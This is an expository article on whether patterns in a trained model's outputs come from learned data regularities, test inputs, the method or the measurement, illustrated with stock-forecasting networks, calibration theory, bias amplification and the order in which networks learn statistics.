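# Is a pattern in a model's output learned, inherited from its data, or made by the method?

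## Four places a pattern in a model's output can come from

A trained model is a function whose parameters were fitted to data. To learn what a model does, researchers often compute a summary number from its outputs, such as the correlation between a stock model's forecasts and last month's returns, and compare it with patterns already known in the field. Any such number is an *output statistic*, and a pattern present in the data before anyone fits a model is a *data regularity*. When the two match, the model may have learned the regularity, but the test inputs, the model's design or the measurement itself can also produce the same number. Researchers usually conclude that the model learned the regularity, but they can't identify the source from the number alone.

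In *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, Fischer and Krauss (2017) trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to forecast stocks in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. For each stock, the network received only the last 240 daily returns (percentage changes in price) and output the probability that the stock would beat the median stock the next day. In a simulation from December 1992 to October 2015, Fischer and Krauss bought the ten stocks with the highest probability each day and sold short (bet against) the ten with the lowest. Over the previous five days, the stocks they bought had fallen by 4.05% on average and the stocks they sold short had risen by 4.54%, while the average stock had gained 0.26%.

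Finance researchers had known since 1990 that stocks which drop sharply tend to recover some of the loss soon afterwards. Fischer and Krauss did not give their network a signal for this reversal as an input, and wrote that it "seems to independently find the stock market anomaly". Döbelt (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, ran a similar exercise with 60-day inputs and data up to 2024, and saw the same profile among the picks. Döbelt also found a preference for industries that had recently done well, and wrote that both patterns "emerge endogenously from gradient descent", the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors.

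The claim is that the network discovered mean reversion. That would be true in a strong sense if recent losers rebounded in the training years, training turned those rebounds into a rule, and the rule would have been different had the losers kept falling. It would be true in a weaker sense if the rebounds came from the way exchanges record prices and the value of the companies never rebounded. It would be false if the network gives low forecasts to recent winners because of an accident in one sample, or because its design pulls every forecast toward an average.

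Suppose a model forecasts a stock's return as f = a + b·r, where r is last month's return and a and b come from a regression on past data. If b is negative, the correlation between f and r across stocks is exactly −1, whether b is −0.5 or −0.0001. Even if past returns contain no reversal, sampling noise makes b negative about half the time, so about half of such models would show perfect mean reversion in their forecasts. Good forecasting results would not show where the pattern came from either, since an accurate model reproduces many statistics of its data whatever mechanism it uses.

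### The output statistic as a function

It helps to write the output statistic as a function of everything that goes into it:

S = S(A, D, X, M)

A pattern in a model's output can come from any of four places. The first is the architecture and fitting method (A), including the loss function and the random starting weights. The others are the training data (D), the inputs at test time (X), and the measurement (M), meaning the metric, the averaging and any selection of cases.

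- Through D comes a *learned regularity*. In 2003 Döbelt's network leaned toward utility stocks and away from technology stocks because utilities had done better in its three training years, although technology went on to return 53.73% that year and utilities 15.09%.
- Through X comes *pass-through*, a pattern copied from the test inputs. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, found that a pretrained forecasting model called Moirai 2.0 beat a standard model of volatility (the typical size of price moves, usually their standard deviation) at five minutes ahead, but the input processing already contained a running average of recent volatility, and that average alone did better still.
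- Through A comes a *method-imposed pattern*, which appears whether or not the training targets contain it. The trading system of Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, multiplies the network's signal by a 15% volatility target divided by the asset's recent volatility, so the final positions shrink in turbulent markets unless the signal happens to offset the formula.
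- Through M comes a *measurement artefact*, such as a correlation that turns positive only because of the way an analyst averages it.

The last of these is the least intuitive, and Upadhyay worked through a full example. He took a fixed, untrained rule that forecasts that a price will return to its average from the last 400 minutes. For each day, he computed the rank correlation between the rule's forecasts and the price moves over the next 30 minutes, then averaged the correlations across days. The result was +0.348, which would be remarkable skill for intraday returns. When he pooled the forecasts from all days, the correlation was −0.026.

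The gap comes from the daily averages. A correlation within one day compares each forecast with that day's mean, which includes prices from later in the day. If the price drifts down during the day, the morning prices are above the mean and are followed by falls; if it drifts up, they are below the mean and are followed by rises. Either way, high prices seem to precede falls, even in a random walk, whose next step is unpredictable. Upadhyay derived the size of the effect for the simplest version, where the forecast is minus the current price and the target is the next step. With n forecasts in a day and step variance σ², the expected covariance within the day is σ²(n − 1)/(2n), although the forecast and the next step are unrelated at each moment. When he gave the real one-minute returns random signs, which removes any real tendency to reverse, the rule still scored +0.331, about 95% of the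 original figure.

Kronos-small, a network pretrained on financial price records, scored +0.188 on the same measure and −0.032 in the pool. Its forecasts correlated 0.857 with the simple rule and did resemble a reversion rule. But the +0.188 score could not show that the market reverted and that the network had learned this. Someone who saw only that score could easily have written that Kronos had discovered intraday mean reversion.

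### Momentum, reversal and volatility clustering

Whether a pattern in the output is surprising depends on how strong it is in the data. Three regularities come up often in work on financial models, and they differ widely in strength and time horizon.

*Short-term reversal* is the tendency of stocks that rose most in the last days or weeks to fall back, and of those that fell most to recover. In *Evidence of Predictable Behavior of Security Returns*, Jegadeesh (1990) found that a stock's return in one month correlates negatively with its return in the next. The correlation turns positive at longer lags, most strongly at twelve months. He used the returns at these lags to forecast each stock's return, then sorted the stocks into ten groups by forecast. Between 1934 and 1987, the top group beat the bottom one by 2.49% a month after adjustment for risk. That figure reflects the whole forecast,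 including the positive correlations at long lags, though it is sometimes taken as the size of reversal alone.

*Momentum* is the tendency of assets that have risen over recent months to keep rising. Jegadeesh and Titman ranked American stocks each month by their past return, bought the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short (*Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, 1993). With six months of past returns and a six-month holding period, the strategy earned 0.95% a month between 1965 and 1989. Ranking on twelve months of returns and holding for three months earned 1.31% a month. The gains are partly temporary. A portfolio built on six-month returns gained 9.5% over the following year, then lost more than half of that over the next two years.

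This version of momentum compares stocks with each other, while another compares an asset with its own past returns. Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen (2012), in *Time series momentum*, found the second kind in all 58 futures and forward markets they studied in equity indices, currencies, commodities and bonds. It lasted up to twelve months and then partly reversed. The investment firm AQR, which publishes the original data, says a strategy that follows each contract's past twelve-month return was profitable for every contract in the 1985 to 2009 sample.

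Momentum and reversal have opposite effects at neighbouring horizons, and a statistic that doesn't separate the horizons will mix them. For example, Jegadeesh and Titman's strategy of ranking stocks over three months and holding them for three earned 0.32% a month, too little to distinguish from zero. When they left a week between ranking and buying, it earned 0.73%. *Short-term Momentum*, a later study of American and international stocks, found that last month's return reverses among stocks that change hands rarely and continues among those that trade heavily. A claim that a model "shows reversal" therefore needs to specify the horizon and the set of stocks.

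*Volatility clustering* is the tendency of large price moves to be followed by large moves in either direction. It is by far the easiest of the three patterns to find. *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) surveys properties that recur across markets and instruments, and the reference page *Stylized Facts* lists eleven of them. Two of these are that successive returns are nearly uncorrelated, and that the correlation between *absolute* returns decays slowly as the time between them grows. For stocks, the absolute return on one day typically correlates 0.2 to 0.3 with that on the next, and the correlation stays positive over many further days. The size of a move is therefore fairly predictable from the size of recent moves, though its direction is nearly unpredictable. A running average of the size of recent moves captures much of this, so volatility clustering in a model's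 forecasts is weak evidence that the model learned anything.

Selection can also produce a volatility pattern. Fischer and Krauss reported that their network tended to pick volatile stocks. Over the 20 days before a trade, the daily standard deviation of returns was 3.24% for the ten stocks bought and 3.64% for the ten sold short, against 2.02% for the average stock. But a score that depends mostly on recent returns will be most extreme for the stocks with the largest recent moves. Taking the top and bottom ten out of 500 therefore picks out volatile stocks even if volatility plays no separate part in the forecast. With 200 stocks on each side, the figures drop to 1.98% and 2.19%, close to the average. A learned preference for volatility could produce the same drop, so these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. They do show how much of the pattern depends on choosing only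 ten stocks per side, which is part of the method.

### Bid-ask bounce

A stock's recorded price can move and then reverse without anyone changing their view of what the company is worth. A dealer buys the stock at one price, the bid, and sells it at a slightly higher one, the ask, earning the difference, called the spread. The recorded price is that of the last trade, which may have been at either price, so it can move back and forth between the two.

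Roll (1984), in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread*, worked out what this does to recorded prices. Suppose the stock's value does not change, the spread is s, and each trade is equally likely to occur at the bid or the ask. If the last trade was at the bid, the next recorded change is either zero or +s, and the previous change was either zero or −s. A recorded fall therefore can never immediately follow another. Over three successive trades, a fall then a rise has probability 1/8, as does a rise then a fall. The product of the two changes is −s² in these cases and zero otherwise, so the covariance of successive changes is −s²/4. Each change has variance s²/2, which makes the correlation −1/2.

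Real prices show much smaller correlations because news also moves them. In an efficient market, where prices already reflect the available information, news adds to the variance but does not change the covariance. Roll could therefore estimate the spread from prices, as twice the square root of minus the covariance. For stocks on the New York and American exchanges between 1963 and 1982, he obtained an average of 0.298% from daily returns and 1.74% from weekly ones. The two estimates should have agreed, and he took the difference as a sign that prices were not perfectly efficient or that expected returns shifted over short periods. Bounce is evidently not the only source of dependence in the price record.

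Bid-ask bounce could account for some of the next-day recovery in the stocks the LSTM chose, and an investor who has to buy at the ask would not receive that part. A stock whose last trade was at the bid gains s/2 on average at its next trade, even if its value doesn't change. At Roll's daily estimate, that is about 0.15%. If every purchase had last traded at the bid and every short sale at the ask, the two sides together would gain about 0.3% a day on paper. Fischer and Krauss reported 0.46% a day before trading costs. The comparison is rough because the spread estimate comes from earlier decades and includes many small companies, and the assumption about the last trades is extreme. Bounce also can't explain why the network chose these stocks, which had moved by more than 4% in a week.

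Bounce can also enter through more than one of the four places. A network trained on last-trade prices can learn the bounce because it is a regularity in D. The same bounce is in the latest prices in X, and it enters M when the analyst scores the forecasts against last-trade prices. Scoring the same forecasts against the midpoint between bid and ask would change only M, while retraining on midpoints would change D. Jegadeesh and Titman left their one-week gap partly as a precaution against this effect.

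### Changing one argument at a time

Attribution means changing one argument of S while holding the others fixed. To test whether the training data produced a pattern, an experimenter compares S(A, D, X, M) with S(A, D′, X, M), where D′ lacks the regularity in question. Changing M requires only saved forecasts, while changing X means running the model again, and changing A or D usually means retraining it.

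In practice, two arguments often change together. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) compared versions of Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasting models, on daily stock returns. With 512 days of input, the public version, trained on general time series, gave a portfolio with a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of volatility) of 2.92 before trading costs. A version trained from scratch on financial data reached 5.42. But the public model was the large size of Chronos and the financial one was the small size, so both A and D had changed. Rahimikia and colleagues caution that the difference in results reflects both the training and the configuration.

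Three tools are most useful for separating the arguments. The first is a *baseline*, a simple rule or model scored on the same task, such as the running average that beat Moirai. A baseline can expose pass-through and measurement artefacts. If a rule computed directly from X yields the same S without training, the pattern is not evidence of learning.

*Surrogate data* are artificial data that keep chosen properties of the real data and are random in all others. They can be used as test inputs to check for pass-through, or as training data to separate learned regularities from those the method imposes. They can also expose a measurement artefact, as the random signs did for the daily correlation. Upadhyay also fed price windows with random signs to the pretrained models, and their forecasts were about as large as on real prices, with ratios between 0.92 and 1.14. The size of the forecasts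 therefore did not depend on any real directional pattern in X. This test cannot show whether the size came from the architecture or the pretraining data, since both stayed the same.

An *ablation* removes or replaces a component of the model and measures what changes, so it tests A. Döbelt in effect ran one when he compared his network with and without a component that stores a small learned vector for each industry sector. The Sharpe ratio after trading costs was 0.69 with the component and 0.39 without it. He concluded that the component works as an industry momentum factor that training recovered from the data.

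The comparison places the sector preference in that component, but calling it "momentum" needs a separate argument. The component adds a fixed amount to the forecast of every stock in a sector. Fitted to three years of data, that amount will tend to be higher for sectors whose stocks beat the median in those years, whether or not winning sectors keep winning. The sector amounts correlated with returns in the training years at 0.97 in the 2007 test and 0.86 in the 2003 test. Their correlation with sector returns in the following year averaged only 0.076 over all 27 test years. The particular sectors the network favoured came from D, but its preference for past winners follows largely from A. A network of the same design would lean the same way after training on sector returns with no persistence.

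## Why accurate models reproduce the statistics of their training data

The sector amounts in Döbelt's network followed average performance in the training years because matching those averages lowered the training error. Training likewise moves any statistic that a model can adjust toward values that lower the error, and a little algebra shows which statistics will match those of the training data.

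### Squared error and the conditional mean

Let x be the inputs, y the quantity to forecast and f(x) the forecast. Squared loss is the average of (y − f)². Write m(x) = E[y|x] for the conditional mean, the average of y over all cases with the same inputs. The loss then splits into two parts:

E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − m)²] + E[(m − f)²]

The cross term vanishes because y − m averages to zero at every x. The first part does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when f equals m. The best forecast is therefore the conditional mean m, and any two models that reach it give the same outputs on the data.

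Real models rarely reach it, but the statistics can match under a weaker condition. Take a feature g, which can be any number computed from the inputs, such as last month's return. Suppose the model could add a small multiple of g to its forecasts and still be a model of the same kind. Moving from f to f + βg changes the loss by

−2β E[(y − f)g] + β² E[g²]

If E[(y − f)g] is not zero, a small β of the same sign makes this change negative, so f was not the best forecast available. At the minimum, E[(y − f)g] = 0. If the model can also add a constant, the same argument with g = 1 gives E[f] = E[y]. Together the two conditions give

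Cov(f, g) = Cov(y, g)

The forecasts have the same covariance with the feature as the outcomes do. This doesn't depend on how the model computes f. If a linear regression and a deep network can both adjust for last month's return, their forecasts will have the same covariance with it.

Training only weakly pushes a model to match a weak pattern in its data. Suppose rises and falls are equally common, and a stock beats the median with probability 0.51 after a fall and 0.49 after a rise. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25, and the ideal forecast has a loss of 0.2499. The constant forecast comes within 0.0001 of the best loss but shows no reversal. "Accurate" therefore has to mean that a model's gap to the best loss is small compared with the gap left by ignoring the pattern, which is a demanding standard for stock returns.

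### Weak reversal in returns, perfect reversal in forecasts

The algebra matches covariances, but researchers usually report correlations, and these can differ greatly between data and forecasts. Suppose returns follow

r_t = −0.1 r_(t−1) + noise

where the noise is unpredictable. Any model that fits this process well forecasts −0.1 r_(t−1). Writing σ² for the variance of returns, and taking the noise to be normally distributed for the last row, the two series compare as follows.

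| Statistic | Returns | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the last return | −0.1σ² | −0.1σ² |
| Slope on the last return | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Variance | σ² | 0.01σ² |
| Correlation with the last return | −0.1 | −1 |
| Share of periods with the opposite sign to the last return | 53% | 100% |

The correlation grows because a forecast leaves out the noise. It equals the correlation in the data multiplied by the ratio of the data's standard deviation to the forecast's, which here is ten. The model has the strength of the reversal exactly right, although comparing −1 with −0.1 could suggest that it exaggerates reversal tenfold. A real exaggeration would appear in the slope. A model with a slope of −0.3, for example, would predict three times as much reversal as it should.

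Sorting stocks by these forecasts ranks them by last period's return in reverse order. The resulting portfolio is a pure reversal strategy, even though reversal explains only 1% of the variance of returns. The large falls and rises that preceded Fischer and Krauss's trades therefore do not measure how much reversal their data contained.

### Probabilities and multicalibration

Models that output probabilities are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. For a yes-or-no outcome y, coded as 1 or 0, the model computes a score s and converts it to a probability f = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The derivative of the loss with respect to s is f − y, so if the model can add multiples of g to its score, the minimum again satisfies E[(y − f)g] = 0.

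If g is 1 for every case, the average predicted probability equals the observed frequency. If g is 1 for technology stocks and 0 for all others, the two are equal within that sector. If g is 1 when the forecast is 70% and 0 otherwise, the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases with that forecast. A model is *calibrated* when this holds at every forecast value.

A model matches only the statistics it can adjust. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed this with logistic regression in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They spread one class evenly over x from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Because the score in logistic regression is a straight line in x, the fitted probability is a smooth S-shaped curve that can't flatten out across the overlap. The curve gets the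 overall frequency right but gives the wrong probability almost everywhere in the overlap.

Larger networks can make many more adjustments. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses "auditors", which are functions c that take the input and the forecast f and return a number between −1 and 1. A forecast is *multicalibrated* to tolerance γ if |E[c·(y − f)]| ≤ γ for every auditor in a chosen set, where y is the outcome. In effect, the forecasts are not off by much on average over any group or weighting of cases that an auditor in the set can represent.

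One theorem concerns networks with n nodes, audited by networks with k nodes. For any α above zero, an n-node network whose loss is within ε of the best for its size is multicalibrated to tolerance √(α + ε), for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

The proof extends the algebra above. If some auditor has E[c·(y − f)] = β, adding βc to the forecast lowers the squared loss by at least β². The combined network needs k + 2 extra nodes, two of which keep the output between 0 and 1. The best achievable loss starts at 1 or less, never rises as the network grows and cannot fall below zero, so adding k + 2 nodes can lower it by more than α at only a limited number of network sizes. At every other size, β² is at most α + ε.

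The guarantee is loose for weak patterns. With 98-node auditors and α = 0.0001, the tolerance is at best 0.01, and a million network sizes may be exceptions. The constant forecast in the 51-to-49 example misses by exactly 0.01, so it would pass. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and does not establish that ordinary training finds a network near the minimum. It supports the claim that big, well-trained networks share their data's main statistics, but it gives little evidence about weak ones such as next-day reversal.

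For language models, the evidence is experimental. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all those trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly.

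Models trained further on human preferences or rewards were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version trained on preferences was clearly miscalibrated, while the original and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were better calibrated. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss because preference training also changes the data.

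### Different computations with the same outputs

Two models that match the same conditional mean make the same forecasts on familiar data, so no statistic of those forecasts can distinguish them. Suppose one model multiplies each stock's last return by −0.1, using returns adjusted for share splits. A second model also multiplies the last return by −0.1, but computes that return from raw prices. If no company in the data split its shares or paid a dividend, the two models agree on every case. Then a company splits its shares two for one, which halves the price without any loss to investors. The first model forecasts no change, while the second computes a return of −50% and forecasts a 5% rise.

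Language models with different designs also assign similar probabilities to words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 small models on identical text in identical order. A third were transformers, which compare each word directly with earlier ones, and the rest were Mamba and RWKV models, which keep a running summary of earlier words. From the 80th training step on, the log-probabilities that any two of these models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more.

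Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the largest factor in how these models behave. Their shared training text could also explain why the models agree. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variance unshared, and these models had at most 169 million parameters. Still, an analyst who found one of these regularities in a transformer's outputs would have little reason to attribute it to the transformer design.

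### Where the match breaks down

The equality Cov(f, g) = Cov(y, g) can fail in several ways, and in each case the method itself may introduce patterns into the outputs.

A model fitted to a small sample can reproduce a pattern that the underlying process lacks, because the minimum satisfies the equality on the training sample, which can differ from the process. With 60 months of returns from the reversal process above, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.13, larger in magnitude than the true slope of −0.1. The estimated slope is positive in about one sample in five, and the forecasts then show perfect momentum in a market that reverses. Regression on many random transformations of the inputs can fail in the same way.

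A very flexible network can reproduce every training label. Its training errors are then all zero, so the equality holds but is uninformative. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a reason why an earlier generation of image classifiers, fitted exactly to small datasets, was poorly calibrated.

Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, also breaks the equality. In a regression on one feature with penalty λb², the coefficient is b = Cov(y, g)/(Var(g) + λ). If λ equals the feature's variance, the reversal slope shrinks from −0.1 to −0.05. With several unrelated features, the penalty shrinks the coefficients of low-variance features most. The penalty therefore partly determines how much each regularity in the data contributes to the forecasts.

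A restricted model can create a pattern that the data lack. Suppose a model can use only the average of the last twelve returns, and the returns follow the same reversal process. The average includes last month's return, so its best coefficient is negative, but the model has to apply that coefficient to all twelve months. As a result, its forecasts have a correlation of about −0.26 with the return six months ago, while the correlation in the data at that lag is one millionth. An observer could mistakenly report that the model discovered a six-month reversal.

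The equality also holds on average over the data used in fitting, so it doesn't limit the model's output on unfamiliar inputs. The share split was an example.

### Bias amplification

The best-known case of a model exaggerating a pattern in its training data comes from image classification. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training images of cooking, but in 84% of the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the share of the more common gender rose by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points for activities where one gender already made up more than 70%.

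This does not contradict the match between predicted and observed frequencies, because that match applies to probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues counted the model's single highest-scoring answer for each image. Suppose the person's gender is clear in 47% of cooking images and impossible to make out in the other 53%, with women making up 66% of both groups. A calibrated model gives "woman" a probability of 66% for each unclear image, so picking the likelier answer labels all of them "woman". The model then labels 84% of all cooking images "woman", even though its probabilities are correct. The real model also chose the activity, so this calculation only shows that choosing a single answer could produce an effect of that size.

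*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) similarly concluded from theory that even the best possible classifier can amplify bias when the inputs separate the classes less well than the classes' base rates do. How amplification is measured also matters. In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Wang and Russakovsky criticised the 2017 measure for mixing different kinds of amplification and ignoring how common each group is.

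In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used Wang and Russakovsky's measure in an experiment where they could set the bias. They divided image classes at random into positive and negative, then inverted the colours of positive images with probability 1/2 − ε and of negative images with probability 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0.3, 80% of inverted images are negative. A network that could detect only the inversion and chose the more likely class would label every inverted image negative.

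The networks did something like this early in training. They quickly became accurate on images that fitted the bias but stayed inaccurate on the rest. Amplification was strongest at this stage and declined as they learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the networks had to predict whether an image was inverted and the object carried the bias, the early networks dampened the bias instead. Whether the networks amplified or dampened the bias depended on which signal was easier to learn.

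Hall and colleagues also varied the networks while keeping the bias in the data fixed, so the changes in amplification came from the method. Amplification was high in networks with few layers or channels, fell as size increased, then rose again in the largest ones. Choosing the more likely class can explain the initial fall, since a weak network has little information except the inversion. It does not easily explain the later rise, because accuracy kept improving with size. Hall and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from overconfidence in the large networks.

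Group size also affects amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on automated scoring of English learners, links amplification to training that gives little weight to under-represented groups. Squared loss gives small groups little weight because correcting an average error δ in a group that makes up a share p of the data lowers the loss by only pδ². For a 10-point error (δ = 0.1) in a group with 2% of the cases, the reduction is 0.0002.

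### The order in which networks learn statistics

Training usually stops before a network has matched every statistic it could, so its outputs also depend on which statistics it learns first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image networks rely at first on the mean and covariance of the pixels. Later they also use higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once.

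Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by giving networks trained on real images two kinds of altered images. For the first kind, they made the smallest edits to images of one class that would match their means and covariances to those of another class. Random guessing among the ten classes would pick the new class 10% of the time, and a network unaffected by the edit would pick it less often. After about 1,000 training steps, a ConvNeXt network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class.

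The second test used generated images that kept each class's mean and covariance but were otherwise as random as possible. The ones based on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person. Networks became good at classifying the generated images early in training, then lost the ability, often ending with below-chance accuracy. Together, the tests show that networks early in training responded to low-order statistics and needed little else to classify images.

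For text, the equivalent statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs and longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues generated sequences with the right token or pair frequencies and no other structure, and measured how well the Pythia language models predicted them. The loss reached a low between 64 and 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,024, then fell again in the larger models. In the largest model, the late improvement was greater further into each sequence, which suggests that the model was inferring the frequencies from the sequence itself. So the model seems to get the same statistic from its training data at first, and later partly from the test input.

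Michaelov and colleagues saw the progression from single words to five-word sequences in all three model designs they tested. At their peak, word frequency, five-word frequency and similarity of meaning to the context together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. Even late in training, the models gave common words higher probabilities than expected from the five-word counts. This could be left over from early training, or it could be a sensible way to predict, since many five-word sequences are too rare to count reliably.

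Image generators also learn pairwise patterns before higher-order ones. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a network to remove noise from photographs. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it did equally well on real images and on random ones with the same mean and covariance. In a simplified model with d input dimensions, they proved that learning a pairwise pattern takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d, while a fourth-order pattern takes at least on the order of d³. For d = 100, that means hundreds of samples for the pairwise pattern and about a million for the fourth-order one.

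Momentum and reversal are pairwise patterns, while volatility clustering, measured as a correlation between squared returns, is fourth-order. A network given raw returns might therefore learn reversal before volatility clustering, even though volatility clustering is much stronger. None of these experiments used prices, so this is a conjecture.

It is also unclear how much of the order in which networks learn patterns comes from the networks themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn the most common patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature. The gap that Bardone and colleagues proved counts against this as a full explanation, because they set the strength of each pattern themselves. But they also proved that the gap disappears when the simple and complex patterns share a correlated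 underlying structure.

Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, likewise found that the data can change how fast networks learn. They separated the pairwise statistics of images from the higher-order ones that encode edges. Networks learned the higher-order statistics far faster when the pairwise statistics resembled those of natural images, even when the pairwise statistics were the same in both classes and so could not help distinguish them. The order in which a network learns these statistics therefore depends on both the method and the data.

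## Comparing forecasts with simple rules

Researchers can't tell from theory alone whether a model has learned a pattern as weak as next-day reversal, so they have to test for it. The easiest test is to score a simple rule on the same task. If the rule does as well as the model, the model's score isn't evidence that the model found anything more complicated. Finance researchers mostly use five such rules as baselines.

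| Baseline | Forecast | A model that beats it did more than |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | The price stays where it is | repeat the latest price |
| Historical average | The mean of past returns | reproduce the asset's long-run drift |
| Exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) | A running average of squared returns, with more weight on recent ones | track the recent level of volatility |
| Heterogeneous autoregression (HAR) | A weighted sum of average volatility over the last day, week and month | combine volatility over several past periods |
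| Ridge regression | A linear function of the model's own inputs, with a penalty on large coefficients | weigh its inputs linearly |

Comparing a model with the no-change forecast can show that its score is high only because prices move little. Upadhyay tested pretrained models on futures contracts that track a stock index. Every model's price forecasts correlated with the actual prices at 0.9996 or more, but the no-change forecast scored higher. The correlations are this high because the price in half an hour is the current price plus a small move, and every forecast already includes the current price.

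The historical average sounds like a harder test than a forecast of zero, but for single stocks it is much easier. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast monthly returns for almost 30,000 American stocks. They measured accuracy as

R² = 1 − Σ(r − f)² / Σr²

where r is the return and f the forecast, so a forecast of zero scores 0. A regression on company size, momentum and the ratio of book value to market value scored 0.16%. Measured against the historical average instead, the same regression scored 3.74%. An average of T monthly returns has an error variance of σ²/T, so with 30 months of data it adds about 3% to the squared error. Their best network gained only 0.40% over a forecast of zero. The choice of baseline can therefore change the score more than the choice of model does.

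EWMA and HAR differ in how much weight they give to older data. In Upadhyay's version, EWMA updates the variance v every minute by the rule 0.95v + 0.05r², which puts about half the weight on the last 14 minutes. HAR, which Fulvio Corsi introduced in 2009, fits separate coefficients to short, medium and long periods, so it can capture the slow decay in the correlation of absolute returns. A model might beat HAR only by following the last few minutes closely.

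### Spanning regressions

When a model's forecasts drive a trading strategy, researchers can also compare its returns with those of simpler strategies. They do this with a *spanning regression*, which *StockGPT* (2024) applies to a transformer trained on stock returns:

y_t = α + β′x_t + ε_t

Here y_t is the return of the model's strategy in period t, and x_t holds the returns of the simple strategies in the same period. The coefficients β are the fixed holdings of the simple strategies that track y_t most closely, and α is the average return left over. If a network's strategy earns 12% a year, a reversal strategy earns 10% and β is 0.6, then reversal accounts for 6 percentage points and α is the remaining 6%. If α is too small to distinguish from zero, the simple strategies *span* the model's strategy.

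*Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026) applies the method to small recurrent networks that forecast next-day stock returns. Buying the stocks with the highest forecasts can easily amount to buying recent losers. With only the market as a control, α was 11.27% a year after trading costs. Adding one-day and five-day reversal strategies as controls lowered it to 10.64%, so reversal explains little of the return. But the return is uncertain, since the second estimate has a t-statistic of 2.16 and a 95% interval from about 1% to 20%.

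The result of such a comparison depends on the controls. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) compares two strategies based on images of price charts. One of them, a convolutional network that reads 20-day charts, had an α of 44.4% a year with all stocks weighted equally, after controlling for the other chart strategy, five standard factors, momentum and short-term reversal. The usual short-term reversal strategy sorts stocks by last month's return, and a network that followed last week's return could still have a large α against it. If the paper used this monthly control, part of the 44.4% could come from reversal over a few days.

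A strategy can also be spanned by the controls without copying them. The other strategy uses an image model called DINO. When larger companies received more weight, its α was 2.0% a year with a t-statistic of 1.17, so the controls spanned it. But they explained only about 13% of the variation in its weekly returns. The part they didn't explain earned too little on average to produce a statistically significant α.

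Researchers can also reverse the regression, using the model's returns to explain the simple strategy's. In *StockGPT*, the model's portfolio spanned nine of eleven standard factors when larger companies received more weight. The paper concludes that the model makes handcrafted strategies such as reversal and momentum unnecessary. That may be a reasonable conclusion for an investor, but the result is weaker evidence of what the model learned, because two strategies can earn money from the same stocks for different reasons.

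### Reading momentum, liquidity and volatility off a network

Gu and colleagues instead asked which inputs their models relied on. They supplied 94 characteristics of each stock, the product of each characteristic with each of eight economic variables, and 74 industry labels, for 920 inputs in all. The models ranged from penalised regressions and decision trees to neural networks with five hidden layers. The test period ran from 1987 to 2016.

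To measure the importance of a characteristic, they set it to zero for every stock, left the rest of the fitted model unchanged, and recorded how far R² fell in the training data. They had converted each characteristic to a rank between −1 and 1, so zero stood for the median stock. Last month's return was the most important characteristic overall, followed by company size. Five of the top seven characteristics described recent price trends, and measures of liquidity and volatility also ranked high. A second measure of importance, based on how sensitive the forecasts were to each input, correlated with the first at 0.84 or more in every model. Five artificial characteristics with no relation to returns ranked near the bottom.

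Because such different methods agree on the ranking, it is unlikely to be the product of one architecture. But all the models received the same inputs, which the researchers had taken from a literature that already linked them to returns. Fischer and Krauss gave their network only raw returns, so any reversal signal had to arise between the inputs and the forecasts, whereas a network that uses momentum supplied as an input has learned much less.

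The importance score also depends on how many similar inputs a model has. Suppose the best forecast is b·x, and the model includes x twice, with a coefficient of b/2 on each copy. Setting one copy to zero leaves an error of (b/2)·x, which lowers R² by only a quarter as much as removing x altogether, so both copies look unimportant. Several of the price-trend characteristics overlap, so their scores partly reflect how the researchers divided up past returns.

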